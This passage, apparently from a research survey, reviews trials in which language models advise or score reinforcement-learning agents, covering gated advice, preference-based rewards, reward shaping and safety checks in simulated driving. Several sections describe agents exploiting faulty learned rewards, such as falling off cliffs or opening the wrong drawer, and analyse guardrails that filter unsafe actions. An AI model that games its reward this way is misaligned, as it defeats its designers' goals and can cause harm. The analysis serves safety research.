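Selective asking might work because the system picks the right moments, or only because it asks rarely. To find out which, Shihab and colleagues compared it with two simpler rules that made the same number of calls. One asked at random moments, and the other made all its calls at the start of training.

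On GoToObj with the smaller adviser, choosing when to ask by estimated value beat asking at random times by 0.019 ± 0.018. With the larger adviser, the advantage was only 0.003 ± 0.017. The paper reports that the first result survives a correction for multiple comparisons, but that is hard to reconcile with an interval that barely excludes zero. On both tasks and with both advisers, the method had no clear advantage over asking early.

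A small amount of early advice therefore explains the gain about as well as the more elaborate method does. In a longer run of 500 episodes, the advantage over never asking shrank to 0.016 ± 0.022. This fits the ledge calculations, where advice helped the beginner but harmed the trained agent.

The method did better in a simulated chain of eight states, where one action moves the agent forward and all others send it back to the start. Here the researchers could calculate the exact value of asking and use it to set the margin. The gate closed 47% of the gap between never asking and having a perfect adviser, with only 0.12 calls per episode. The idea may be sound but hard to apply when the system has to estimate the value of asking from limited experience.

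Shihab and colleagues prove that the system never makes a call to the language model worth less than its price, provided that the margin β is always at least as large as the error in Δ. In BabyAI, the required margin came to about 2.14, which is larger than any return the agent could gain, so a system that uses it never calls the language model. The guarantee still holds, but only vacuously, because the system makes no calls.

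Most of that margin allows for chance in the sampled answers. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so making it 100 times smaller would take about 10,000 times as many. The successful runs used a margin of 0.002–0.003 based on past errors, which the proof does not cover. This margin was meant to be large enough 90% of the time, but in the cases where asking seemed worthwhile, it was large enough only 47% of the time. Setting a separate margin for those cases raised the figure to 85%.

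### Testing an answer before acting on it

Once the adviser has answered, the system in Shihab and colleagues' study still has to decide whether to obey. For each action, the agent keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the return that would follow. It accepts the advised action a only if

lower(a) ≥ highest upper estimate of any action − ε

where ε is the loss it will tolerate. Shihab and colleagues call an action that passes this test *certified*. The agent must also rate the advised action at least as highly as its own choice.

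Suppose the advised action is estimated to return between 0.55 and 0.65, and the highest upper estimate for any action is 0.75. The advice passes when ε = 0.25, because 0.55 is above the threshold of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, but it fails when ε = 0.10, because the threshold rises to 0.65. If the estimates are correct, an action that passes has an expected return at most ε below that of the best action. In BabyAI, the estimates come from a neural network that is still learning, so the researchers describe them as approximate.

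The certificate limits how much return the agent can lose, but it doesn't limit harm. If a full crossing of the ledge is worth 1, a robot with two steps left can lose at most 0.1 by stepping off. At ε = 0.25, the certificate would allow a fall at any of the last five steps. The comparison with the agent's own choice would usually prevent such a fall, but only if the agent already knew that the other action was better.

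To see whether the test rejects bad advice, the researchers replaced half of the adviser's valid answers with plausible wrong ones and ran eight seeds. Without the test, the agent carried out every wrong answer. With it, the agent carried out about 48% of the wrong answers and 65% of the right ones.

The test is a weak filter. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it would let through 65 right and 48 wrong ones, which lowers the wrong share only from 50% to 42%. The agent acts on far fewer wrong answers mainly because the test rejects so many answers of both kinds. Turning the test off raised the return slightly, by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal, because rejecting good advice lowered the return more than avoiding mistakes raised it.

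They also varied ε and the share of wrong answers, with ten seeds for each combination. Smaller values of ε generally let fewer wrong answers through, but none produced a reliable gain. At ε = 0.05, no answer could pass the test, so the system stopped requesting advice.

The filter was even less effective in another simulated chain, where the adviser kept repeating its mistakes and 88% of its answers were wrong. The reported rates imply that the agent followed about 26% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones. Of the answers it followed, 86% were wrong, almost the same share as without the filter, and the return hardly changed.

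This weakness is hard to avoid because the agent judges the advice by its own estimates. Early in training, when advice could help most, those estimates are too poor to separate good advice from bad. They improve later, but by then the agent needs advice less.

### What each gate leaves out

A gate based on the language model's confidence uses it as a proxy for how dangerous its suggestions are. The gate can filter out low-confidence mistakes, but it gives confident ones nearly full weight and doesn't account for how good the agent has become. It is therefore least reliable against persistent errors, especially since Huang and colleagues found that stated confidence can be high even for dangerous plans.

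A gate can use the agent's uncertainty as a substitute for its hazard. Such a gate triggers fewer requests for advice as the agent learns, which is an advantage over blending by the adviser's confidence. But this relies on the adviser being better wherever the agent is unsure, and it doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong. The gate can also stop being selective. In an earlier ten-seed version of the BabyAI experiment, Shihab and colleagues found that an uncertainty gate triggered requests at nearly every step on GoToObj, and the return was 0.071, compared with 0.188 without advice.

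Estimating the value of advice comes closest to comparing the two hazards directly, because it considers both the adviser's likely answer and what the agent would do without it. But it compares them by return, so it would steer the agent away from danger only as far as danger lowers reward. It also needs the most information, and in BabyAI it did no better than asking early in training. When mistakes only waste time, a small budget of early advice seems a reasonable simple default. Near a ledge, early advice would still need a separate safeguard.

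None of these trials measured harm directly. The key-and-door tasks, the maze and the BabyAI tasks have no unsafe states. Shihab and colleagues report a rate of "unsafe" acceptance in their simulated chains, but "unsafe" there means that the agent carried out an action that was not the best one. Frozen Lake does have unsafe states, but both teams that used it reported the reward without the number of falls. They could have counted the falls by recording the square on which each episode ended.

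## Trials in which language models score an agent's progress

A language model can also guide an agent by scoring the states the agent reaches, without choosing its actions. One wrong score cannot by itself make an agent, such as a robot, walk off a ledge. But the agent learns from thousands of scores, so a repeated error can teach it to walk towards the edge.

### From rankings to rewards

Many of these systems have the language model choose which of two states is closer to the goal, then fit scores to its choices, rather than having it score states directly. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which combines ratings with rankings, ratings worked well when a task had a clear overall measure of progress, but rankings were more reliable in long or visually ambiguous tasks.

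The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each state s a score σ(s) and assumes that the adviser prefers state b to state a with probability

P(b over a) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(a) − σ(b)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose the adviser compares positions 5 and 6 on the ledge ten times and picks 6 nine times. The best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If the adviser picks each position five times, the best-fitting difference is 0. In practice, a neural network produces the scores, so it can also score states the adviser never compared.

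Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, reward the agent with the difference between successive scores:

rₜ = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

The scores of two states provably converge as the language model's answers about them approach an even split. A model that is only guessing therefore produces a reward near zero, which is what a designer would want.

A consistent mistake has the opposite effect. If the adviser picks position 5 all ten times, a larger gap always fits the answers better, so the gap keeps growing until training stops. The robot then loses a large amount of reward for moving forward. The method treats inconsistency as a sign of error, which suits advisers whose errors are mostly sampling noise. It suits the strongest models less well. Kelly and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors recurred on every try.

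### Four advisers, six tasks

Lin and colleagues tested four older language models on three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks. In the grid worlds, the agent has to reach a target with no locked doors in the way (NoLock), one (Lock) or two (MultiLock). The table shows the share of 1,000 pairs that each model ranked correctly, then the share that the fitted scores ranked correctly.

| Adviser | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
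|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Mixtral | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The scores are usually more accurate than the rankings, probably because the network learns from many similar comparisons and some isolated errors cancel out. Llama-3 8B's rankings in Lock were barely better than guessing, so they gave the network almost no useful information to learn from.

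The researchers then trained PPO agents with five seeds for each reward. In the grid worlds, when GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B provided the rankings, agents rewarded for score differences learned fastest and reached the highest final reward. With rankings from the two weaker models, agents failed to learn Lock or MultiLock, whether the reward was the score or the score difference.

In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward without falling, score differences did worse than direct scores when the scores came from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two states and so led the weaker models to favor going faster instead of just moving forward. The results are returns, so they don't show how often the robot fell.

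Score differences prevent one kind of exploitation. Without discounting, they add up to the last score minus the first, so a robot gains nothing by stepping back and forth. With direct scores, it could collect a reward on every step by waiting in a high-scoring place. But score differences alone give the agent no reason to finish quickly. Lin and colleagues suggest that their method doesn't need a penalty for each step, but they used one in every task except Reacher, where they penalized force instead. In a separate test with three seeds, the size of the penalty mattered much less for score differences than for direct scores.

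### Asking for several rankings

To test repeated queries, Lin and colleagues simulated advisers by flipping correct rankings at random, separately for each repeat. In MultiLock, with advisers that were 60% accurate, asking once about each pair gave an average return of about 0, while asking ten times gave a nearly optimal return. A majority of ten such answers is right only about 73% of the time, so smoothing across pairs probably contributed much of that result. This is the best case for repetition, since none of the simulated errors were persistent.

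Repetition also helped with real answers from Mixtral. In NoLock, Lock and two of the control tasks, agents learned faster and earned higher returns with five answers per pair than with one. The gain was largest in Lock, which suggests that some of Mixtral's errors there were sampling noise. In Inverted Pendulum, one of the control tasks, the return counts the steps before a pole tips over, so a higher return meant that the agent kept the pole up longer. But five answers per pair required five times as many queries, and using the extra queries to rank more pairs might have helped as much.

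Lin's master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025), extends the method to teams by ranking states from each agent's point of view. In one task, two agents must press two switches to open a door. With one answer per pair of states, agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings reached the best possible return, those trained on a compressed Llama 3.1 70B's rankings learned more slowly, and Llama 3.1 8B failed. With a second answer per pair, the 70B model's agents also reached the best return. In another task, where five pistons push a ball, GPT-4o handled the physics poorly, and agents learned more slowly from its rankings than from either Llama model's.

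Lin also used a hand-written ranking rule as a benchmark. In a rescue task, the rule always favoured clearing rubble that blocked a passage, even when the agent was standing next to other rubble that it would have to clear later. This error is persistent, and agents learned slightly more slowly with the rule than with GPT-4o. All the results for teams come from three seeds.

### When wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged

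In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of reward shaping never changes which policies are best. It adds this bonus to the task's own reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Φ, the *potential*, can be any bounded score. Over an episode, the bonuses mostly cancel, because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it. Only −Φ(s₀), from the first state, and the discounted potential of the last state remain. If every final state has a potential of zero, all policies' returns shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

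Violating the condition on final states can change the best policy. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the far end, and the adviser gives "fallen" a potential of 5 and every other state 0. The best policy is then to step off immediately, unless the designers set the 5 to zero, which makes crossing the best policy.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the theorem to language models' scores. They conclude that bad scores can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. In a three-state example, they used potentials 10–20 times as large as the reward. The best policy's return fell from 0.90 to −5.05, but that policy was still the best. The example does not follow the rule about final states. With a potential of 1 everywhere except the final state, the return should be −0.10, but the paper reports 0.71.

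Their proof also has a gap, because the potential depends on the agent's current subgoal. When the subgoal changes, one step adds a score for the old subgoal and the next subtracts a score for the new one, so the two don't cancel. If finishing a subgoal scores 1 and starting the next scores 0, the agent keeps a bonus of about 1 for each subgoal it finishes, which can change the best policy. Scoring the next state against the next subgoal would close the gap.

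The theorem's guarantee does not cover Lin and colleagues' agents, because their score difference replaces the true reward instead of adding to it. Without discounting, the best policy is the one that ends in the state with the highest score after subtracting any step penalties. If the adviser consistently ranks leaning over the edge above standing upright, the agent should learn to lean. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, also point out that the method can lead to worse policies. Using the theorem's exact formula would not help, because without a true reward every policy would earn the same and the agent would have nothing to learn.

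The theorem usually doesn't cover reward code written by a language model either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus on every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for a milestone avoids that problem but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Even when the theorem applies, it does not limit accidents during learning. Suppose the potential rises from −0.9 at the start of the ledge to 0 at the far end, and "fallen" has the required potential of 0. A robot that steps off at the start immediately receives a bonus of 0.9. Crossing is still the best policy, because it brings the same total bonus plus the reward at the end, but a robot that has never reached the end has not yet learned this. If the potential rises from 0 to 0.9 instead, the best policy is the same, but a fall near the end brings a penalty of almost 0.9. The theorem applies equally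 to both designs, although the first could cause many more falls.

### Learning from labels close to chance

Müller and Kudenko follow the theorem's conditions by adding the bonus to the true reward, setting final potentials to zero, and keeping the other potentials below the reward for reaching the goal. In their tests, a simulated robot arm performed tasks such as opening a microwave, and small vision-language models ranked pairs of images. The models chose correctly 48–75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side.

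Agents learned faster with this bonus than with the task's reward alone, although only slightly on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. RL-VLM-F, which uses the learned score directly as a reward, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison, even when combined with the true reward. Each result is an average of five runs.

One of the models, Ovis2, chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the images showed. Showing the images in random order turns this persistent error into something like sampling noise, because each state appears second about half the time. The bias then mostly cancels out, and the scores move closer together. Designers can remove some persistent errors by varying the question, even when repeating it would not help.

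Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a simulated adviser of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Agents whose adviser was less than 50% accurate tended to start out worse than agents with no adviser. But even when every label was wrong, the agents eventually learned to open a door. This agrees with the theorem and shows that the true reward can overcome a completely persistent error. The door task has no unsafe states, so the slow start only delayed learning.

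### Rewards based on similarity

An older method compares the agent's behaviour with a written instruction. A vision-language model converts recent images into one list of numbers, u, and the instruction into another, v. The reward is their *cosine similarity*:

u · v / (|u| |v|)

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. It measures how much the images and the instruction have in common, not whether the agent has done what the instruction asks.

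Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give the example of an agent told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance". Doing these in the wrong order is dangerous, but the agent can still earn a high score because it has done both. An agent told to pick up a tool and fix a machine may earn a reward just for picking up the tool. When the researchers reversed image sequences, cut them short or put "do not" in front of instructions, the scores stayed high.

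One study trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, and two other environments. In Minigrid, where the agent had to visit objects in order, agents with two kinds of similarity reward scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for plain PPO. Agents that received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations scored 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity reward rewarded agents for falling off cliffs, which is direct evidence that a faulty score can reward an unsafe state.

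Testing the reward model before training did not reveal the problem. In Crafter, a survival game, at least 98% of the test examples that the models accepted were correct, yet agents trained with these rewards scored 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for plain PPO. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to situations that the examples did not cover. The Crafter instructions also contributed, since they omitted what to do when a zombie attacks.

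### False positives against false negatives

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives. In one experiment, they either removed rewards from a share of the places that should have them or added small rewards to the same share of the whole map. The added rewards lowered scores more. But the comparison is uneven, because most of the map should have no reward, so the same percentage produces many more false positives than false negatives.

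A second experiment shows more clearly the effects false positives can have. The researchers read the agent's position from Montezuma's Revenge and calculated the rewards themselves, so they controlled the errors exactly. All agents also received an exploration bonus.

| Extra reward | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100% |
| Also paid near each target | 73.3% |
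| Paid in any order | 16.7% |

The third group reached dead ends more often, including falls from cliffs, because an agent that fell close enough to a target could still collect a reward. The last group kept heading for the final door without the key. In both groups, the same place or action earned an undeserved reward every time rather than at random, so the agents could learn to seek it out, much as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to write "python".

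Huang and colleagues count the agents with no extra reward as the extreme case of false negatives. That makes sense when another signal, here the exploration bonus, can guide the agent instead. Without the bonus, PPO always reached the exit when given correct extra rewards and never did without them, so in that case withholding every reward would have been as bad as any false positive.

Their theoretical argument treats the reward as an estimate h(s) of the best return available from each state. An earlier theorem gives a tighter limit on the agent's loss if the estimates are "pessimistic", which means that for every state

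h(s) ≤ highest value of [r + γh(s′)] over all actions

A false positive can break this condition by making h(s) too high, and a false negative can break it by making the estimate for the next state too low. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and is two steps away, with γ = 0.9. The correct estimates are 0.9 for the first state and 1 for the second. If the second is wrongly 0, the right-hand side for the first state is also 0, which is less than 0.9. Huang and colleagues conclude that false negatives are safer because they only make estimates too low, but the theory doesn't establish a general difference between the two kinds of error. The experiments are better evidence on whether one is safer.

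### A stricter reward

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, rewards the agent at most once for each instruction, and only if the similarity passes a threshold that about 90% of genuine successes would pass. It also subtracts from the reward the share of recent steps on which the instruction appeared complete, so a share of 30% reduces the reward from 1 to 0.7.

With BiMI, the two Minigrid scores rose from 12.4 and 19.4 to 37.5 and 33.6, and agents in Montezuma's Revenge received very little reward for falling off cliffs. But scores in Crafter fell, because survival there depends on repeating actions such as drinking, and BiMI gives less reward for signals that occur often. Combined with the exploration bonus, BiMI clearly outperformed the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

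A threshold can also help newer models. *VLAW* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives in 40 hand-checked attempts. A threshold filters out only the wrong answers to which the model gives a low enough probability.

### Better models and the wrong drawer

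Larger and more specialised models still make these mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that trained on an assembly task using only a vision-language model's rewards. The rewards kept rising, but the agent never completed the task.

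In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a rising success rate can hide a rise in harmful failures. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a recent reward model for robots. Over five runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, while the rate at which the robot failed and opened another drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With a correct reward from the simulator, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

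The same thing happened on a real robot. Before training, it opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. After training in simulation, it did so in 24.2% of trials with Robometer and 10.0% with the correct reward.

Robometer looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. However, it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most other failures achieved little and were easy to recognise.

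Luo and colleagues explain the result by comparing average scores. At first, training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32, so both outcomes became more common at the expense of the other failures, which averaged about 0.18. Wrong-drawer failures could therefore increase without scoring higher than successes.

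Designers can apply this rule before training by scoring and labelling a few hundred attempts. It was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In one block-stacking arrangement that the rule flagged, Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

The researchers also found a remedy that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not mention to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, and on the real robot wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%. However, this remedy can hide unsafe behavior. If the robot opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass on the way, the new images would show the glass still standing, and the score would not reflect the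 damage.

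## Collisions in simulated driving, with and without learned safety checks

Driving simulators record every collision, so they test safety more directly than tasks that report only reward. Several studies below use highway-env, a simple simulator of multi-lane roads in which the agent repeatedly chooses to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. Others use CARLA, which has towns, pedestrians and cyclists. In both, a car can avoid most collisions by hardly driving, so a collision rate means little without the car's speed or distance travelled.

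### Small language models on the highway

In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, a University of Virginia team compared three kinds of driver in highway-env: a DQN agent, a language model that chose every action, and DQN agents trained with extra rewards from a language model. The language models were Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, which can run on a single graphics card. The DQN agents trained on a simplified highway for 20,000 or 50,000 steps. Each driver then faced 100 test episodes on that highway, on a standard highway, and at a merge.

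The drivers were given their own speed and the *time to collision* in their own lane and the two beside it. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speeds. The language model used to produce the reward was given only the car's speed and the time to collision in its current lane, before and after each action, and it returned a score from 0 to 10.

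The table shows the share of episodes without a collision, with a speed score in brackets. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more. The agents in the table trained for 50,000 steps.

| Driver | Highway | Simplified highway | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no language model | 89% (0.68) | 79% (0.64) | 73% (0.74) |
| Qwen3 alone | 87% (0.23) | 72% (0.26) | 31% (0.56) |
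| Gemma3 alone | 91% (0.07) | 94% (0.05) | 75% (0.14) |
| DQN, Qwen3 scores, dense | 91% (0.32) | 89% (0.26) | 90% (0.30) |
| DQN, Qwen3 scores, averaged | 57% (0.78) | 57% (0.73) | 54% (0.79) |
| DQN, Qwen3 scores, centred | 80% (0.70) | 79% (0.60) | 74% (0.73) |
| DQN, Gemma3 scores, dense | 95% (0.23) | 91% (0.22) | 91% (0.39) |
| DQN, Gemma3 scores, averaged | 99% (0.26) | 96% (0.21) | 98% (0.34) |
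| DQN, Gemma3 scores, centred | 97% (0.22) | 96% (0.20) | 97% (0.37) |

Gemma3 scored 94% on the simplified highway while averaging 20.5 metres per second, close to the slowest speed the simulator allows. At that speed the other cars soon pull ahead and leave the road almost empty, which makes the score less impressive. Qwen3 drove fastest at the merge, where it also crashed most.

Most of the agents with language-model rewards had fewer collisions than plain DQN, but they also drove much more slowly. The agent with centred Qwen3 scores drove about as fast as plain DQN and was no safer. The one with averaged Qwen3 scores drove faster and crashed far more often. The table therefore doesn't show that the scores made driving safer at a given speed. Plain DQN also became safer as it slowed down during training. Between 20,000 and 50,000 steps, its collision-free share on the standard highway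 rose from 63% to 89%, while its speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

Some of the extra caution may not depend on what the scores measure. A collision ends the episode, so a positive score on every step gives the agent more to lose by crashing. A constant score of 0.8 might have a similar effect, even though it contains no advice. The team did not test a constant score.

### One reward under three names

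The three schemes combine the environment's reward R with the language model's score s, both between 0 and 1. The dense scheme adds them, which gives R + s. The averaged scheme takes half of each, which gives (R + s)/2. The centred scheme first subtracts 0.5 from the score, so the sum R + s − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and then rescales that range to run from 0 to 1:

(R + s − 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = (R + s) / 2

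The centred reward is therefore the same as the averaged one, and the dense reward is twice as large. All three have the same optimal policy, although doubling the reward can change how DQN learns.

With Qwen3's scores, however, the averaged and centred agents were 20–23 percentage points apart on every road. The team attributes such differences to how each scheme balances the two signals, but that cannot be right if the rewards are the same. Either the code differed from the description, or two runs with the same reward produced agents that drove very differently. The team used a single training seed, 42, but fixing the agent's seed does not necessarily make a language model's scores repeatable.

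If this gap arose by chance, it is unplanned evidence that training with a noisy adviser can give very different collision rates. The evidence is weak because the same two agents drove on all three roads and plain DQN might vary just as much. A similar gap after 20,000 steps makes a difference in the code somewhat more likely. With Gemma3's scores, the averaged and centred agents were never more than 2 points apart after 50,000 steps.

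### When caution is a mistake

The prompt for choosing actions told the language models to put safety first but to aim for about 30 metres per second when the road was clear. In one example, the car was travelling at 25 metres per second with 6 seconds to collision. This was twice the margin the prompt required for accelerating, but both models kept the same speed. In another, the car had 1 second to collision in its own lane and 4 seconds in the lane to the right. The prompt recommended changing lanes, but both models chose to slow down.

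An overly timid choice only wastes time, but an overly bold one could cause a crash if the car cannot brake soon enough. Sampling noise would produce both kinds of mistake, so two models erring in the same direction suggests a persistent error.

Caution also makes unsuccessful agents look safe. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of rewarding a driving agent in CARLA, with three seeds for each. The table gives test results for five of them.

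| Source of the reward | Trips completed | Collisions per episode | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM: similarity to a goal description | 0% | 0.00 | 3.6 m |
| LORD: dissimilarity to a dangerous scene | 0% | 0.07 | 4.1 m |
| Revolve: code written by a language model | 40% | 0.60 | 134 m |
| VLM-RL: safe and dangerous descriptions | 40% | 0.10 | 138 m |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 187 m |

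The agent trained with VLM-RM had no collisions because it barely moved. LORD had only 0.07 collisions per episode, but it drove just 4.1 metres per episode, so its rate was about 17 collisions per kilometre, compared with about 1 for DriveVLM-RL.

DriveVLM-RL uses a vision-language model to compare an overhead view with two descriptions, one of a clear road and one of a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, a larger vision-language model also describes the danger. The trained agent drives without either model.

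Huang and colleagues emphasise that DriveVLM-RL's collisions were gentler than VLM-RL's, with an average impact speed of 1.75 km/h compared with 10.09 km/h. DriveVLM-RL averaged more collisions per episode (0.20 compared with 0.10), although the difference is well within the variation between seeds. Whether DriveVLM-RL is safer therefore depends on whether harm is measured by the number of collisions or their severity.

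They also removed the penalty for collisions to test whether agents could learn to drive safely from the adviser's scores alone. During training, these agents hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists an average of 476 times per run, compared with 556 and 608 for agents trained with two other rewards. The scores may have helped, but the standard deviation was 176. With hundreds of collisions remaining, a team that had to avoid accidents during training could not rely on this adviser in place of a collision penalty.

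### Bad reward code and steadier advice

In *HCRMP*, Chen, Leng and colleagues (2025) measured how much revision improves reward code. They tested AutoReward, in which a language model writes the code and then revises it after training, on overtaking and merging in CARLA, each with light, medium and heavy traffic.

Agents trained on the first version of AutoReward collided more often than plain PPO agents in all six conditions. When overtaking in heavy traffic, for example, they collided in 52% of episodes, compared with 38% for PPO. After the designers had revised the code five times, AutoReward agents collided less often than PPO agents in all six conditions, and their collision rate when overtaking in heavy traffic fell to 30%.

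In HCRMP, the team's own system, the agent drives, while the language model describes the scene and sets weights for goals such as safety, comfort and efficiency. Another component retrieves passages from traffic regulations and technical standards to keep the weights from fluctuating. In medium traffic, in a difficult scenario that the researchers call the "trilemma", the full system collided in 31% of episodes. Without the stabilising component, it collided in 52%, and its rewards fluctuated more.

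This is one of the few results that connect unsteady advice with more collisions. However, the regulations may have made the weights more accurate as well as steadier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variance. The two figures also come from separate comparisons, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why every version in the second did worse than the full system in the first.

### A predictor that can overrule the adviser

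SARAD replaces random exploration with decisions from a language model, the adviser, and rewards its DQN agent for imitating them. A *collision predictor*, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, checks the adviser's decision before the car carries it out. If the predictor estimates a high risk, fixed rules take over, for example by braking hard.

A small network called a discriminator calculates the imitation reward. It estimates the probability D that an action came from the adviser, and the agent receives

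−0.2 × ln(1 − D)

At D = 0.9, this comes to 0.46, which is more than the 0.4 the agent earns for driving at top speed. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to copy the adviser, including its consistent mistakes.

*SARAD* reports average episode length, not collision rates. An episode ends at a collision or after 40 seconds. The table shows how the average over the last 80,000 training steps changed as the researchers added components.

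| Components | Average episode |
|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 23.25 s |
| Language-model exploration and a conventional predictor | 24.38 s |
| The same, with the imitation reward | 24.41 s |
| The same, with retrieved driving experience | 24.39 s |
| The same, with a language model as the predictor | 24.88 s |

The full system lengthened the average episode by 1.62 seconds. About 70% of that gain came with the first change, which introduced the adviser and a predictor together, so their separate effects are unknown. Most of the rest came from replacing the conventional predictor with the fine-tuned language model. The imitation reward and the retrieved experience made almost no difference at this stage, although the imitation reward added about half a second when averaged over all of training. The evidence of benefit is clearest for the predictor, and there is no evidence that the adviser would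 make exploration safer without it.

An episode without a collision lasts 40 seconds, so an average length of 24.88 seconds means that at least 38% of episodes ended in a collision. If the risk of collision is constant throughout an episode, the share is roughly 65%, compared with 70% for plain DQN. On that estimate, the improvement is small, and the car still crashes in most training episodes. The learning curves show one representative run per configuration, so the improvement could partly be luck.

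The researchers trained the predictor on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 from safe moments. Safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones on the road. If 2% of actions were dangerous and the predictor classified 90% of each kind correctly, fewer than one in six of its alarms would be real. The paper gives neither the predictor's miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) nor its false-alarm rate.

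### What an imperfect check is worth

In the ledge calculation, suppose an adviser with a hazard of 0.10 decides every step, and a check catches a share c of its unsafe suggestions. If the replacement action is always safe, the remaining hazard is 0.10 × (1 − c), which is proportional to the check's miss rate, 1 − c.

Without a check, the chance of at least one accident in 20 steps is 88%. A check that catches 90% of unsafe actions lowers it to 18%. To lower the chance to 5%, the check would have to catch about 97% of them.

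A check that shares the adviser's errors is much less useful. If 44% of the adviser's unsafe suggestions are persistent errors, a check that catches nine in ten random errors but no persistent ones catches only half of the unsafe suggestions overall. The chance of an accident is then 64%, whereas a test with only random errors would have put it at 18%.

SARAD's adviser and predictor are both Qwen models. Models from the same developer tend to share mistakes, so the predictor may overlook the same dangers as the adviser. But the researchers trained the predictor on actual collisions, which may have taught it to recognise dangers that the adviser misses.

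The replacement action can also fail. If it leads to an accident 20% of the time, the check that catches 90% leaves a hazard of 0.028 per step, and the chance of an accident in 20 steps rises from 18% to 43%. A designer therefore needs to test the check and the fallback together.

### Stepping in before it is too late

A check can detect collisions accurately and still act too late. Suppose a car with a turning radius of 12 metres is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wide obstacle 6 metres ahead. A check that looks one half-second step ahead would find no collision, because the car covers only 5 metres in that time, but the car can no longer steer clear.

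Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard to look further ahead. It is a language model with 1 billion parameters that learned by reinforcement learning. The signal it learned from is the car's *margin*, the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which becomes negative after a collision. The value of an action is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes that action and then does its best to recover:

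value(action) = highest, over all recovery policies, of the smallest future margin

If the best route after steering left has margins of 3, 1 and 2 metres, steering left has a value of 1, the smallest of the three margins. If every route after driving straight on ends in a collision, driving straight on has a negative value, and ReGuard replaces it with the highest-value action. The formula ignores speed and comfort, but for the driving tests the researchers also included reaching the far end of the road.

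The main test used a simple simulated road with two obstacles. The table shows the results when each system steered the car itself. A failure means the car collided with something or left the road.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading a text description | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
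| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

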